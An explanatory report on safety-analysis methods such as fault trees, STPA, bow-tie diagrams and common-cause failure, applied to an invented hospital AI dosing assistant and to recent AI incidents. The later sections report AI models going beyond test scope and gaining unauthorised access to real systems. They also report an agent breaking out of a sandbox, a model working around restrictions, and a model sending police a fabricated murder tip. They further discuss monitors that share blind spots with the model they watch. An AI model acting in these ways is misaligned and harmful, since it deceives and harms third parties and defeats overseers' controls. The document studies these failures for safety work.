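The doctor's approval appears in all three sets, so a better check by the doctor would help in every case. If the hospital removed that check and let the assistant place orders itself, a wrong weight would be enough on its own to cause an overdose. IEEE's *Fault Tree Analysis* describes a minimal cut set with only one event as a single point of failure.

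The meaning of a fault tree depends on how its AND and OR gates are grouped. Touzet and colleagues sketch a fault tree for an AI disinformation campaign that destabilizes an election. Its branches are convincing fake media AND a failure of human oversight OR targeted delivery to persuadable voters OR amplification by a platform's algorithms. Read literally, this means that amplification alone would destabilize the election, even with no fake media to amplify. They probably meant that the campaign needs fake content, a failure to catch it and some way to spread it, which brackets would have made clear.

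### Joining the two trees

An event tree shows the order of events but not their causes, so analysts usually attach a small fault tree to each failure branch. The fault tree shows which combinations of causes could produce that failure, but not the order of events. In the hospital example, the fault tree for the pharmacy failing to stop the order contains causes W, F and I. The initiating event has its own fault tree, which contains W and M.

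Analysts have to combine the fault trees before simplifying them, because the same cause can appear in more than one. In Boyer's spacecraft, a failed controller appears in the trees for both "leak not detected" and "leak not isolated". In the hospital, the wrong weight causes the bad suggestion and also prevents the alert. An analyst who treated the bad suggestion and the missing alert as independent would think path 4 much less likely than it is.

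Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), the component-by-component search mentioned earlier, can help fill in the bottom of a fault tree. For each possible failure, the team records the cause, the effect and what would prevent it. For the weight field in the record, the failures might include a blank entry, an out-of-date value and the wrong unit. An extended version, FMECA, ranks the failures by how severe, how frequent and how hard to detect they are. The main benefit is thoroughness, since the team has to consider even the dull components. But FMEA considers failures one at a time, and Stamatelatos and colleagues warn that analysts cannot make a fault tree just by combining FMEAs.

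### Looking for accidents in which nothing breaks

If a child's weight is wrongly recorded as 25 kg, the assistant calculates the right dose for that weight and the pharmacy software correctly finds the dose suitable for it, so neither has failed. In the *STPA Handbook*, Leveson and Thomas (2018) argue that accidents in which no component fails have become common as software has made systems more complex, and that methods based on component failure tend to miss them.

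One of their examples is the Mars Polar Lander. Its software had to shut down the descent engines as soon as the spacecraft landed. The landing legs produced false sensor signals when they unfolded, which was normal, but nobody had put this in the software requirements. The software registered a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface. The sensors, legs and software all worked as designed.

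STPA treats safety as a problem of control. A controller, which can be a person, an organisation or a machine, acts on something and receives feedback about the result. It chooses its actions using a process model, which is its picture of the situation. This could be a doctor's beliefs or data stored in software, such as whether the spacecraft has landed. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) traces the lander's crash from false feedback to a wrong process model, an unsafe command and the loss of the spacecraft.

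The analysis has four steps.

**1. The analyst defines the losses, the hazards and the boundary.** The loss is an injury to a child. In STPA, a "hazard" is a dangerous state of the whole system. This is closer to what the medical-device standard calls a "hazardous situation" than to a source of harm. The hazard here, labelled H-1, is "a patient is about to receive a dose above the safe limit". The boundary encloses what the hospital can change: its records, its rules and how staff use the assistant. The hospital cannot change what the model learned in training, so that falls outside the boundary.

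**2. Draw the controllers and their feedback.** Analysts normally draw a diagram, with the most powerful controller at the top. A table holds the same information:

| Controller | Control action | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Medicines committee | Sets the rules for using the assistant | Monthly incident reports |
| Doctor | Orders a dose | The suggestion, the record, the sight of the child |
| AI assistant | Suggests a dose | The recorded weight and diagnosis |
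| Pharmacist | Releases or holds the order | The order and any alert |
| Nurse | Gives or stops the drug | The child's breathing |

The right-hand column shows that the assistant and the pharmacist rely on the record and receive no feedback from the child. Only the doctor and the nurse could notice that a toddler cannot weigh 25 kg.

The assistant may not belong in the left-hand column, since officially it only advises. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, met this problem when they applied STPA to three AI systems. One was an algorithm under development in the Netherlands to warn doctors of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in premature babies. They argue that if a hospital required its doctors to act on the warnings, the algorithm would in effect be a controller. Another system, which sets insulin doses for people with diabetes, is a controller because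 no human approves each dose. They advise analysts to decide a system's role by how people use it.

**3. List the unsafe control actions.** *Applying Systems Thinking to System Safety Requirements* gives four ways in which a control action can be hazardous. Applied to the hospital, they suggest these entries:

| Type | Unsafe control action |
|---|---|
| A necessary action is missing | The pharmacist does not hold an order that exceeds the safe limit [H-1] |
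| An unsafe action takes place | The assistant suggests a dose for 25 kg when the child weighs 11 kg [H-1] |
| The timing is wrong | The doctor cancels the order after the nurse has given the drug [H-1] |
| The action stops too soon or lasts too long | The nurse continues a drip after the child's breathing has slowed [H-1] |

A complete entry names the controller, the action, the type of problem, the circumstances that make the action unsafe and the hazard it leads to. The circumstances matter most, because suggesting a dose for 25 kg is safe if the child weighs 25 kg. Each entry converts easily into a requirement. In training slides published by IPA, a Japanese technology agency, the entry "Computer opens catalyst valve when water valve not open" becomes a rule that the computer must not do so.

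**4. Write the loss scenarios.** These explain why a controller would take the unsafe action. Two for the hospital might be:

- A nurse weighs the child in pounds, and the record accepts the number as kilograms. The doctor believes that the assistant compares each weight with the child's age. It doesn't, and the doctor approves the overdose.
- The hospital tested the assistant on adults. An update allows it to suggest doses for children too, and staff start using the new feature before the medicines committee has heard of it.

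The second belongs to a class that Rismani and colleagues consider specific to AI, in which a system's abilities or uses change faster than its safeguards. They also found many scenarios in which one team got no feedback from another or users misunderstood what a system could do.

Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison, STPA found all the causes that older methods found, and more, at lower cost. But they developed STPA, and some of the comparisons they cite are presentations at STPA workshops. Rismani and colleagues show that people can apply STPA to AI, but they did not run a fault tree on the same systems to see what each method would miss. Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, suspect that event trees and fault trees alone are too simple for catastrophic AI risks, but they only "encourage" companies to use STPA, a weaker endorsement than they give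 most of the techniques they review.

STPA does not produce a probability. Leveson and Thomas doubt that human behaviour and software are random in the way a probability calculation requires, and they object to describing accidents as chains at all. An author who needs a chain can still use STPA to search for causes and then put them in order. The unit error in the first loss scenario was already in the fault tree, as W, but the doctor's mistaken belief, which explains event D, was not.

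### Writing down what people saw, believed and did

According to Boyer, fault trees usually include three kinds of human error: those made before the initiating event, those that cause it, and those made in response to it. In the hospital, these could be a nurse entering the wrong unit, a doctor opening the wrong patient's record before consulting the assistant, and a pharmacist ignoring an alert.

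"Pharmacist error" is a poor description of an event because it gives the hospital nothing to fix. A better description includes what the person saw, believed and did, and what mode the machine was in. Leveson and Thomas describe a fatal 2012 crash in Moscow, in which a Tupolev aircraft landed so softly that the switches detecting weight on its wheels did not activate, leaving it in a mode that blocked reverse thrust. The pilots believed reverse thrust would work as usual, so they applied high engine power to stop sooner. This was reasonable given what they believed, but in that mode the aircraft sped up and hit an embankment.

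A San Francisco hospital made a similar dosing error in 2013, without any AI. A 16-year-old boy was due to take one antibiotic pill. An extract from the doctor Robert Wachter's account on the blog Isegoria explains how two reasonable policies contributed to the error. The hospital required orders for patients under 40 kg to be in milligrams per kilogram of body weight, and the boy weighed 38.6 kg. Another policy meant that the pharmacist needed the doctor to re-enter the order in plain milligrams. When she did, the order screen was still set to milligrams per kilogram, so it multiplied the dose by the boy's weight, and he received 38½ pills.

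Written as events, the doctor's part looks like this:

| | Re-entering the order | The overdose alert |
|---|---|---|
| Machine mode | Milligrams per kilogram | The order can continue once the doctor closes the alert |
| Saw | The usual order screen | One more alert among many |
| Believed | The number meant milligrams | The alert had no clinical importance |
| Did | Entered the full dose | Closed the alert |

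In its account of the alert, EyeWorld reports that the doctor had dozens of unfinished tasks and more sick children waiting. The boy had a major seizure, according to The Doctor Weighs In's *Wachter’s Digital Doctor Explores the Dark Side of Health IT*, and later recovered. The preconditions included an overloaded pharmacy and a nurse working on an unfamiliar floor, both of which the hospital's investigation found, according to KevinMD's *The downsides of automating health care* (2015).

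### How readily people accept an AI's answer

In an AI scenario, "believed" is often the hardest entry to justify. Many chains depend on someone accepting a wrong answer, and scenario writers tend to assume that people will either always notice the error or never notice it. Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated recommendations and disregard contrary information. Two recent experiments with doctors give some idea of its size.

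The first, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, was a randomized trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Its 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73.3% on average for their reasoning, against 84.9% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. If both groups did equally well on the three cases with sound recommendations, the gap on the other three was about 28 points.

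Over-trust may not explain all of that gap. The comparison group had good advice on every case, so the doctors with flawed advice also had less help. A third group with no AI would have separated the two effects. An earlier mammogram experiment, summarized in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, is stronger evidence that wrong advice makes doctors less accurate than no advice would. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of images correctly when the AI's suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Among inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. It is hard to believe that they would have done so badly with no suggestion.

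The second experiment is closer to the hospital scenario, and its results are more reassuring. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) put 38 intensive-care doctors in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a monitor, a paper chart and an actor playing the nurse. Each doctor treated six patients with sepsis, choosing doses before and after seeing a recommendation that supposedly came from an AI. Two of the six recommendations were dangerous. The doctors said they would stop 83% of the dangerous recommendations, or 92% including cases where they asked for a second opinion. They would also have stopped 29% of the safe ones. When the nurse argued for a dangerous dose, two junior doctors gave in.

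Several features of the study made the errors easier to catch. The dangerous doses were extreme, nobody was in a hurry, and the doctors knew that nobody had yet tested the AI on patients before treatment. They also had to commit to their own dose before seeing the AI's suggestion. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which clinicians deferred more to an AI when they saw its suggestion before making their own judgement. A busy doctor in the invented hospital sees the suggestion first, and a dose of about double the right amount may not look absurd.

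Eye-tracking glasses showed that after seeing a dangerous recommendation, the doctors looked longer at the AI's screen but didn't spend more time looking at the patient's chart or monitor. They seem to have rejected bad doses because the doses looked wrong, without investigating the cause. In the wrong-weight scenario, a doctor who did this would prevent one overdose but leave the child's wrong weight in the record, where it could affect the next prescription.

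Scenario writers should also hesitate before assuming that an unsure person will stop and ask. In five experiments reported in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), access to AI advice nearly eliminated people's willingness to suspend judgement, although the advice was usually wrong. Paying participants for accuracy helped somewhat. Warnings can help too. In a trial with 72 doctors, reported in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, half saw a traffic-light rating of how reliable each recommendation was, along with ChatGPT's general accuracy. They scored 7.6 points higher than the rest. The scenario should therefore include what appears on the screen next to an AI's answer.

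### Checking the causal order

A first draft of the chain for the hospital might read:

1. The record gives the child's weight as 25 kg instead of 11 kg.
2. The hospital is short of staff.
3. The assistant suggests an overdose.
4. The doctor trusts the assistant too much.
5. The doctor approves the dose without correcting it.
6. The pharmacy software shows no alert.
7. The nurse gives the drug.
8. The child's breathing slows, and nobody notices in time.

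Two tests improve it, both based on rules that Murray and colleagues follow when they build scenarios of cyberattacks.

The first test is whether the later events could happen without this one. The assistant would suggest the same overdose in a fully staffed hospital, so step 2 should be removed. If the shortage makes it more likely that nobody notices the slow breathing, the author can list the shortage as a precondition. Step 1 passes the test. An overdose could also result from a misread guideline, but that would be a different scenario with its own cut set.

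The second test is whether two steps describe the same failure. Steps 4 and 5 do, because the doctor approves the dose out of excessive trust. The author should merge them. If an analyst gave each step a one-in-five chance and multiplied the two, the chain would look five times less likely than it is.

Numbering the steps can also hide a connection between them. Step 6 comes after the doctor's approval, but the wrong weight in step 1 causes it. The author should note this next to step 6, or readers will assume that the pharmacy software is an independent check.

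### How finely to split the steps

"The doctor approves the dose" could be one step, or it could be split into ten, in which the doctor opens the order, reads the suggestion, looks at the weight, compares it with the child, and so on. Murray and colleagues see advantages in splitting. Smaller steps are easier to estimate because an expert has fewer factors to weigh at once. Splitting also makes it easier to see where a safeguard would help most. And smaller steps match the narrow skills that AI tests measure, so a test score can inform the estimate for a particular step.

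For deliberate misuse, Murray and colleagues divide the frequency of the initiating event into the number of attackers and the number of attempts each one makes, since AI could increase either. They split the probability that the chain runs to its end most finely, because it is the most complicated part of their risk calculation. Apart from the two tests above, they have three rules:

- Keep splitting until an expert can estimate each step and the steps cover every way in which AI makes a difference.
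- Avoid steps whose outcome would send the rest of the chain down a different path.
- Stop when choosing the smaller steps would introduce more error than one overall estimate.

The last rule usually applies when records show how often something happens but not why. Suppose the invented hospital knows from audits that its pharmacy misses 10 of every 100 overdoses. An author splits this into "the software is down" and "the pharmacist ignores the alert", and experts estimate that these account for 6 in 100. The other four have causes nobody thought to include, such as the pharmacy being closed during the night shift. The detailed version therefore understates the risk by 40%, though it looks more rigorous than the audit figure, which already included every cause, known or not.

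Splitting a scenario into too many steps causes another problem when several experts are involved. Asked whether "the doctor overlooks the weight", one expert may picture an exhausted doctor, and another a confident one who never reads that part of the screen. If their answers are averaged at each of ten such steps and then combined, the result may not match any accident that could really happen. Experts who estimate the overall outcome can imagine different routes to it and still be answering the same question. Estimating ten steps also takes them far more time than estimating one.

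Murray and colleagues developed these rules while modelling cyberattacks and do not report testing finer and coarser versions of one scenario against real outcomes. Boyer similarly advises developing fault trees to the level at which data exist. In the invented hospital, the pharmacy therefore stays as one step, since the audit covers it. The doctor's approval needs at least two steps, which are whether the doctor sees the assistant's suggestion before choosing a dose and whether the doctor then accepts it. The assistant changes both, and the hospital's old records cannot show by how much.

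## How are barriers represented, and why do they fail together?

The invented hospital has three barriers that could protect the child: the doctor's check, the pharmacy's check and the nurse's watch over the child's breathing. An event tree shows them in order, and a fault tree shows how each could fail. A bow-tie diagram shows which barrier protects against which danger.

### The bow-tie diagram

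A bow-tie diagram has one critical event at its centre, usually the moment when people lose control of the hazard. Threats that could cause the event go on the left, and its consequences go on the right. Lines connect each threat and consequence to the event, and barriers sit on these lines. Preventive barriers, on the left, can stop the event, while mitigating barriers, on the right, limit the damage after it.

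In the hospital, the critical event could be "the nurse gives the child an overdose". The left side then has two lines:

- The record shows the wrong weight → *doctor's check* → overdose
- The assistant misreads the dosing guideline → *doctor's check* → *pharmacy's check* → overdose

The right side also has two:

- Overdose → *nurse watches the child's breathing* → *antidote* → brain damage or death
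- Overdose → *prompt explanation to the family* → the family refuses further treatment

The pharmacy's check is missing from the wrong-weight line because, as the fault tree showed, it cannot catch that error. A bow-tie shows the gap without algebra, so it is easier to present to a nurse or a hospital manager. The diagram misleads if its author copies every barrier onto every line.

Whether a barrier counts as preventive or mitigating depends on the choice of critical event. If the critical event is "the assistant suggests an overdose", the doctor's check moves to the right-hand side of the diagram and counts as mitigating, but the hospital's protection stays the same.

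Bow-ties suit accidents in which one event follows another. Hartsell, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2021) point out in *ReSonAte* that the diagrams cannot show complex interactions between events, but consider them good enough for many hazards of self-driving vehicles. Scenarios likely to involve feedback between people and software also need STPA, for example when doctors check an AI assistant's work less carefully the longer it goes without an error.

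### What to write about each barrier

A label such as "pharmacy's check" is enough for the diagram but not for the scenario. A full entry for the barrier answers five questions:

| Question | Pharmacy's check |
|---|---|
| What does it detect? | A dose above the safe range for the recorded weight |
| What does it do? | Alerts the pharmacist, who holds the order |
| Who owns it? | The chief pharmacist |
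| What makes it fail? | A wrong weight, a software outage, an ignored alert, a closed pharmacy |
| How often does it fail when called upon? | 10 times in every 100 overdoses, according to audits |

A barrier's owner is responsible for noticing when it stops working and has the authority to repair it. Without an owner, a barrier can stay broken for months.

Engineers call the figure in the last row the probability of failure on demand. A demand is an occasion when the barrier has something to stop. Suppose the pharmacy handles 50,000 orders a year, of which 100 are overdoses, and it misses 10 of the overdoses. Its probability of failure on demand is 10%. Dividing the 10 misses by all 50,000 orders would give 0.02%, but nearly all of those orders were safe and did not test the barrier.

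A small number of tests gives a poor estimate of how often a barrier fails. A filter that fails one time in seven has about a one-in-twenty chance of passing 20 tests in a row.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes one of its own barriers in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. A classifier, meaning a program that sorts behaviour into categories, looks for attempts by a model to probe or escape its test environment, and for unexpected internet access. When it finds either, it blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a human. This answers the first two questions in the table. To use the classifier in a scenario, an author would also need to know who responds to alerts at night, what the classifier tends to miss, and how often.

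### How dependable are the usual AI barriers?

Most AI scenarios draw on the same six barriers:

| Barrier | What it does | A common reason for failure |
|---|---|---|
| Model refusal | The model declines a harmful request or stops before a harmful action | The model misjudges the situation |
| Output filter | A separate program blocks harmful content | The filter is switched off |
| Access limit | Keeps the model away from tools, data or networks it does not need | Somebody sets it up wrongly |
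| Monitoring | Looks for dangerous behaviour, live or in records | The search misses some records or comes too late |
| Human review | A person approves the action first | The reviewer trusts the AI too readily |
| Incident response | Staff contain the harm and warn the people affected | Nobody notices the incident |

Recent evidence about them comes mostly from incidents, which prove that a barrier can fail but seldom reveal how often it holds.

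One test did measure how often a model's own restraint failed. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported on an exercise in which it asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and Anthropic's usual safeguards against cyberattacks were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs, or 21%, and affected real people and organisations. The rate of failure on demand could be higher, since some runs may never have given the model a reason to leave the simulation. The figure also does not apply to ordinary use, where the safeguards are on.

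Filters can fail because they are not running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports a very large example. Test scores do not cover this kind of failure, so the scenario's author has to add it. If a filter misses 5% of harmful answers when it is on, and it is off for 10% of conversations, it misses 14.5% overall (10% plus 5% of the remaining 90%).

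Access limits can fail because a model breaks out or because people leave a gap. *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (The Straits Times, 2026) mentions an OpenAI agent that broke out during a security test and then breached systems at the AI platform Hugging Face. When Anthropic reviewed recent internal tests of unreleased models, it found no case of a model breaking through the boundary of its sandbox, the walled-off environment for testing, to reach outside resources. It found several configuration errors that models had used, but none led to a breach of outside systems.

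Similar errors by an outside partner had worse results. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests built by that partner. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet.

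The search for these incidents also shows the limits of monitoring. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what a model did in each test, and found three incidents. It had relied on an AI agent for this search, which missed a batch of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff noticed the gap in August while collecting transcripts for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The missing batch contained the fourth incident, from January.

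Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. A person reading one flagged transcript a minute, eight hours a day and 250 days a year, would need about 77 years to get through them. The wider search found the same four incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

Human review is therefore practical only for a small share of what AI systems do, and reviewers make mistakes. The doctors in the simulated intensive-care ward, for instance, failed 17% of the time when they faced dangerous recommendations.

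### Why two barriers are often worth less than they seem

Suppose a company has an output filter and a monitor, and each fails 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, both barriers fail in 10% of 10% of cases, or 1%. But sometimes a single cause disables both, which engineers call a common-cause failure. For example, if the filter and the monitor run on the same server, one power cut disables both.

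The simplest way to allow for it is the beta-factor method. Beta (β) is the share of each barrier's failures that come from a shared cause, and Q is each barrier's total failure on demand. The probability that both fail is roughly:

P(both fail) = βQ + [(1 − β)Q]²

Suppose a fifth of each barrier's failures have a shared cause, so that β is 0.2:

1. The shared cause disables both barriers in 0.2 × 10% = 2% of cases.
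2. Each barrier also fails for reasons of its own in 0.8 × 10% = 8% of cases.
3. Both fail for separate reasons at the same time in 8% × 8% = 0.64% of cases.
4. The total is 2% + 0.64% = 2.64%.

A modest shared cause has made the double failure more than two and a half times as likely. With other values of beta, the results are:

| Share of failures with a shared cause | Both barriers fail |
|---|---|
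| None | 1% |
| One tenth | 1.8% |
| One fifth | 2.6% |
| Half | 5.3% |
| All | 10% |

In the last row, the second barrier adds nothing.

A third barrier of the same kind doesn't help much either. If the three were independent, they would all fail in only 0.1% of cases. If the shared cause disables all three, they all fail in 2% + (8%)³, or about 2.05%, of cases, which is less than a quarter below the rate for two barriers. The company would do better to keep two barriers and halve the probability of the shared cause, which would lower the rate to 1.8% even if each barrier still failed 10% of the time.

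Beta is hard to estimate for AI because there are few records of barriers failing together. A practical alternative is to test both barriers on the same cases. If the filter misses 100 harmful answers and the monitor misses 26 of those 100, the monitor's failure rate behind the filter is 26%, however well it does on other cases. A beta of 0.2 implies the same rate. Touzet and colleagues found that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook such dependencies. This omission is likely to make the estimates too low when a scenario has several barriers.

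### What AI barriers have in common

A monitor built on the same model it watches is the clearest example of a shared cause. If a model doesn't recognise that an action is harmful, a second copy reviewing the transcript may not recognise it either. Anthropic's use of Claude to review Claude's transcripts carries this risk. The review found the four known incidents again, so Claude can recognise at least some of its own misconduct, but this doesn't show how many unknown incidents the review missed.

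A mistaken belief can also weaken several barriers at once. In the four cybersecurity incidents, somebody wrongly thought the tests were offline, so the access limit was missing and the models' instructions repeated the mistake. The same error may have weakened the models' restraint, since a model that believes it is attacking a simulation has less reason to hold back. The safeguards against cyberattacks were already off, as is standard in such tests. A diagram of the tests might have shown the access limit, the models' restraint and the safeguards as three barriers, when only the restraint was in place, possibly weakened.

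People can also be a shared cause of failure. If the same small team answers the monitor's alerts and approves the agent's actions, a busy night weakens both checks. Written rules can be a shared cause too. If a company uses one list of forbidden actions both to instruct a model and to decide what its monitor looks for, anything missing from the list gets past both the instructions and the monitor.

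To find shared causes, an author can compare the "What makes it fail?" entries for all the barriers in a scenario. Any cause that appears under more than one barrier needs its own place in the fault tree, like the wrong weight in the hospital example. Using a different model, supplier or team for a second barrier can make it more independent of the first, even if its own failure rate is no lower.

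### When a barrier depends on the conditions

A single failure rate can hide that a barrier works well on most days and badly on a few. Hartsell and colleagues designed ReSonAte to address this problem in self-driving vehicles. It gives each barrier in a bow-tie diagram a probability of success that depends on the current state of the vehicle and its surroundings, including any faults, conditions such as the weather, and the readings of onboard monitors. One monitor checks whether the current situation resembles the data used to train the vehicle's driving software.

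Their main example is an obstruction in the road. Automatic emergency braking is the last barrier before a collision. It becomes less likely to succeed as rain gets heavier, and it does not work at all if the radar has failed. ReSonAte calculates how often a collision would occur in a given state, *s*, like this:

rate of collisions in *s* = rate of the preceding event in *s* × probability that each barrier in between fails in *s*

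With several barriers, the calculation multiplies their failure probabilities together. This assumes that the barriers have no failure modes in common, but conditioning each probability on the state accounts for some shared causes. Suppose, with invented figures, that two barriers each fail 5% of the time in dry weather and 30% in rain, and that it rains a fifth of the time. Each fails 10% of the time on average, so multiplying the averages gives a 1% chance that both fail. Multiplying separately for each kind of weather gives 0.25% when dry and 9% in rain, which averages 2%. ReSonAte can account for rain because it is part of the state, but it cannot account for a shared cause that the state leaves out.

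In 600 simulated drives, ReSonAte's risk estimates correlated strongly with the collisions that occurred. Each calculation took about 0.3 milliseconds, not counting the time to run the monitors. The researchers had used the same simulator to measure how often the threats arose, so the result is weaker evidence about real roads. They also reported preliminary results for an underwater vehicle.

In 2025, Touzet and colleagues extended part of this idea to advanced AI. They list the bow-tie among the tools developers could adapt, and they want risk models to change as new test results and incidents come in. ReSonAte goes further by recalculating the risk while the vehicle is moving. Anthropic's classifier also works live, but it is meant to stop dangerous tasks, not to estimate risk.

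Authors can use the same approach without software by writing the conditions next to each failure rate. Claude Mythos 5's 21%, for example, applies when internet access is on and the safeguards against cyberattacks are off.

### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* disclosed several cases in which Claude took actions on real websites that it should not have, including one that involved a murder inquiry.

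Anthropic had told Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. According to the company's account, quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), the instructions barred the model from logging in, opening accounts, buying things, giving out personal data or sending anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions".

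At 11:27 p.m. on July 18, the model reached a Philadelphia police page that described an unsolved murder and had a form for public tips. It wrote that it might have information and that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the page. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) notes that the page contained no description of the killer. The model left the name and contact fields empty and submitted the form.

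The police website marked the tip as spam, so it never reached the Real-Time Crime Center, where staff would have vetted it. Anthropic discovered what had happened 72 days later, on September 28. The police say the company told them on October 7, while Anthropic says it was October 8. The department called the delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

| Barrier | Owner | What happened |
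|---|---|---|
| Instructions to the model | Anthropic | Failed: they did not cover forms |
| The model's own restraint | Anthropic | Failed: it sent an invented statement to the police |
| Monitoring | Anthropic | Failed to detect the tip for 72 days |
| Spam marking | Philadelphia police | Held |
| Vetting by the Crime Center | Philadelphia police | Not called upon |
| Incident response | Anthropic | Began only after the discovery; the police heard nine or ten days later |

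Anthropic attributes most of the behaviour it disclosed that day to "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction when it should stop. The false tip does not fit that pattern well, since no instruction prohibited submitting a form. Anthropic says Claude was apparently producing example content and not trying to mislead anyone. If so, a rule against deception might not have helped, because the model may not have treated the tip as a statement to real people.

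The only barrier known to have held, the marking of the tip as spam, belonged to an organisation that did not know about the test. According to ABC News, officials did not explain why the tip went to spam, so nobody outside the department can judge whether the next one would. One success is too little evidence for giving this barrier a low failure rate. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police were unaware of the tip until Anthropic told them, and only then found it in the website's records. The spam marking therefore had a drawback, since somebody at the Crime Center might have questioned the tip in July if it had arrived there, though it would also have taken up their time.

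According to The Straits Times, Anthropic shut down the testing process and added a validation step for future tests. It also built tools that blocked all the cases it had disclosed. Its engineers already knew those cases, so blocking them is weak evidence of how the tools would perform on new ones.

The company also turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring worked. This barrier is more independent of the others because it can stop a false tip even if the instructions have a gap, the model shows no restraint and the monitor misses the attempt. It can still fail if someone wrongly believes internet access is off, as happened in the four cybersecurity incidents.

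## What does a scenario of AI misinformation look like?

On the night of 3 December 2025, a magnitude 3.3 earthquake shook Lancashire in northwest England. Nobody reported damage, but a photograph spread on social media that seemed to show a badly damaged railway bridge in Lancaster. Network Rail, which runs Britain's tracks, stopped trains over the bridge for about an hour and a half while staff inspected it. The bridge was intact, and the photograph was fake, probably made with AI. According to 1News' *Trains cancelled over AI-manipulated photo of damaged UK bridge* (2025), 32 passenger and freight services ran late.

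### The Lancaster bridge in five parts

1. Hazard and initiating event: Image generators let anyone make a realistic picture of a damaged bridge. Somebody posts one of the Carlisle Bridge in Lancaster.
2. Preconditions: People have just felt an earthquake, so damage is plausible. It is the middle of the night, when few people can go and look. Network Rail's procedures tell staff to act on unconfirmed reports.
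3. Intermediate events: The picture spreads. Network Rail learns of it in the early hours of Thursday, stops the trains and sends a safety team.
4. Barriers: The inspection shows that the bridge is sound. By about 2 a.m., according to PetaPixel's *AI-Generated Photo of Damaged Bridge Temporarily Halts Rail Services* (2025), the disruption is over.
5. Harm: Thirty-two services run late, at a cost to passengers and taxpayers.

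The hazard is the least certain part of this scenario. *When a fake photo stops the trains* (2025), by the law firm CMS, noted two weeks after the incident that nobody had verified where the image came from and that AI was only suspected. The OECD's *AI-Generated Fake Bridge Collapse Image Disrupts UK Rail Services* (2025) still classes the case as an AI incident because the picture misled the railway and delayed trains.

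Even if AI did make the picture, the hoax may not have needed AI. The transport minister Lord Hendy told Parliament that Network Rail had treated the image like any unconfirmed report, such as a phone call from a member of the public (Parallel Parliament, *Railways*, 2025). A convincing phone call might therefore also have stopped the trains. AI probably makes such hoaxes more common by reducing the skill they take, but it may not make each one more likely to succeed.

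Network Rail's response to the hoax picture both caused the harm and limited it. In the hoax scenario, stopping the trains is the event that causes the delay, and the inspection is the barrier that ends it. If the bridge really were damaged, stopping the trains would be a barrier. Writing "Network Rail's response" as a single step would obscure the difference between these two actions.

The railway still has good reason to stop first and check afterwards. ORR (2020), the British rail regulator, describes the opposite mistake of failing to stop trains when the danger was real. After storms badly damaged the Lamington Viaduct in Scotland in late 2015, Network Rail let several trains cross, some at more than 100 miles an hour, before it discovered the damage. A court fined it £10,000. Suppose, with invented figures, that stopping the trains costs £50,000 and a derailment would cost £50 million.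 Stopping is then worthwhile if the chance of a derailment is above one in a thousand. Hoaxes would have to outnumber genuine warnings by hundreds to one before Network Rail should ignore warnings.

Checking faster is a better way to reduce the harm. Hendy mentioned CCTV, drivers' reports and sensors on structures, which Network Rail consults while its staff travel to the site. If a camera had shown within ten minutes that the bridge was undamaged, far fewer trains would have been late.

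### Four readings of an election fault tree

In Lancaster, one organisation had to act on one picture. To change an election, a fake has to influence many people, and the chain is harder to write correctly. The earlier fault tree from Touzet and colleagues, in which a disinformation campaign destabilizes an election, is an example. It joins four events as C AND U OR T OR A, without brackets:

- **C**: AI generates convincing, personalised fake media
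- **U**: human oversight fails to detect the fakes
- **T**: AI-driven micro-targeting delivers them to persuadable voters
- **A**: the platform's recommendation algorithms amplify them

Readers can add brackets in three ways, each with a different meaning. Each way produces its own minimal cut sets, using the same algebra as the hospital example. The last column shows the probability of the top event if every event had an independent 10% chance, a figure chosen only for comparison.

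| Reading | Minimal cut sets | Probability of the top event |
|---|---|---|
| (C · U) + T + A | C·U, T, A | 19.8% |
| C · (U + T) + A | C·U, C·T, A | 11.7% |
| C · (U + T + A) | C·U, C·T, C·A | 2.7% |

The top row is the literal reading, because AND is conventionally applied before OR, as multiplication is before addition. On this reading, micro-targeting alone is enough to destabilize an election, and so is amplification alone. In the middle row, amplification alone is still enough. The bottom row always requires fake media, but it allows an undetected fake to destabilize an election even if no voter sees it.

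Brackets alone cannot produce the version that Touzet and colleagues probably meant. The OR between U and T also has to become an AND:

C · U · (T + A)

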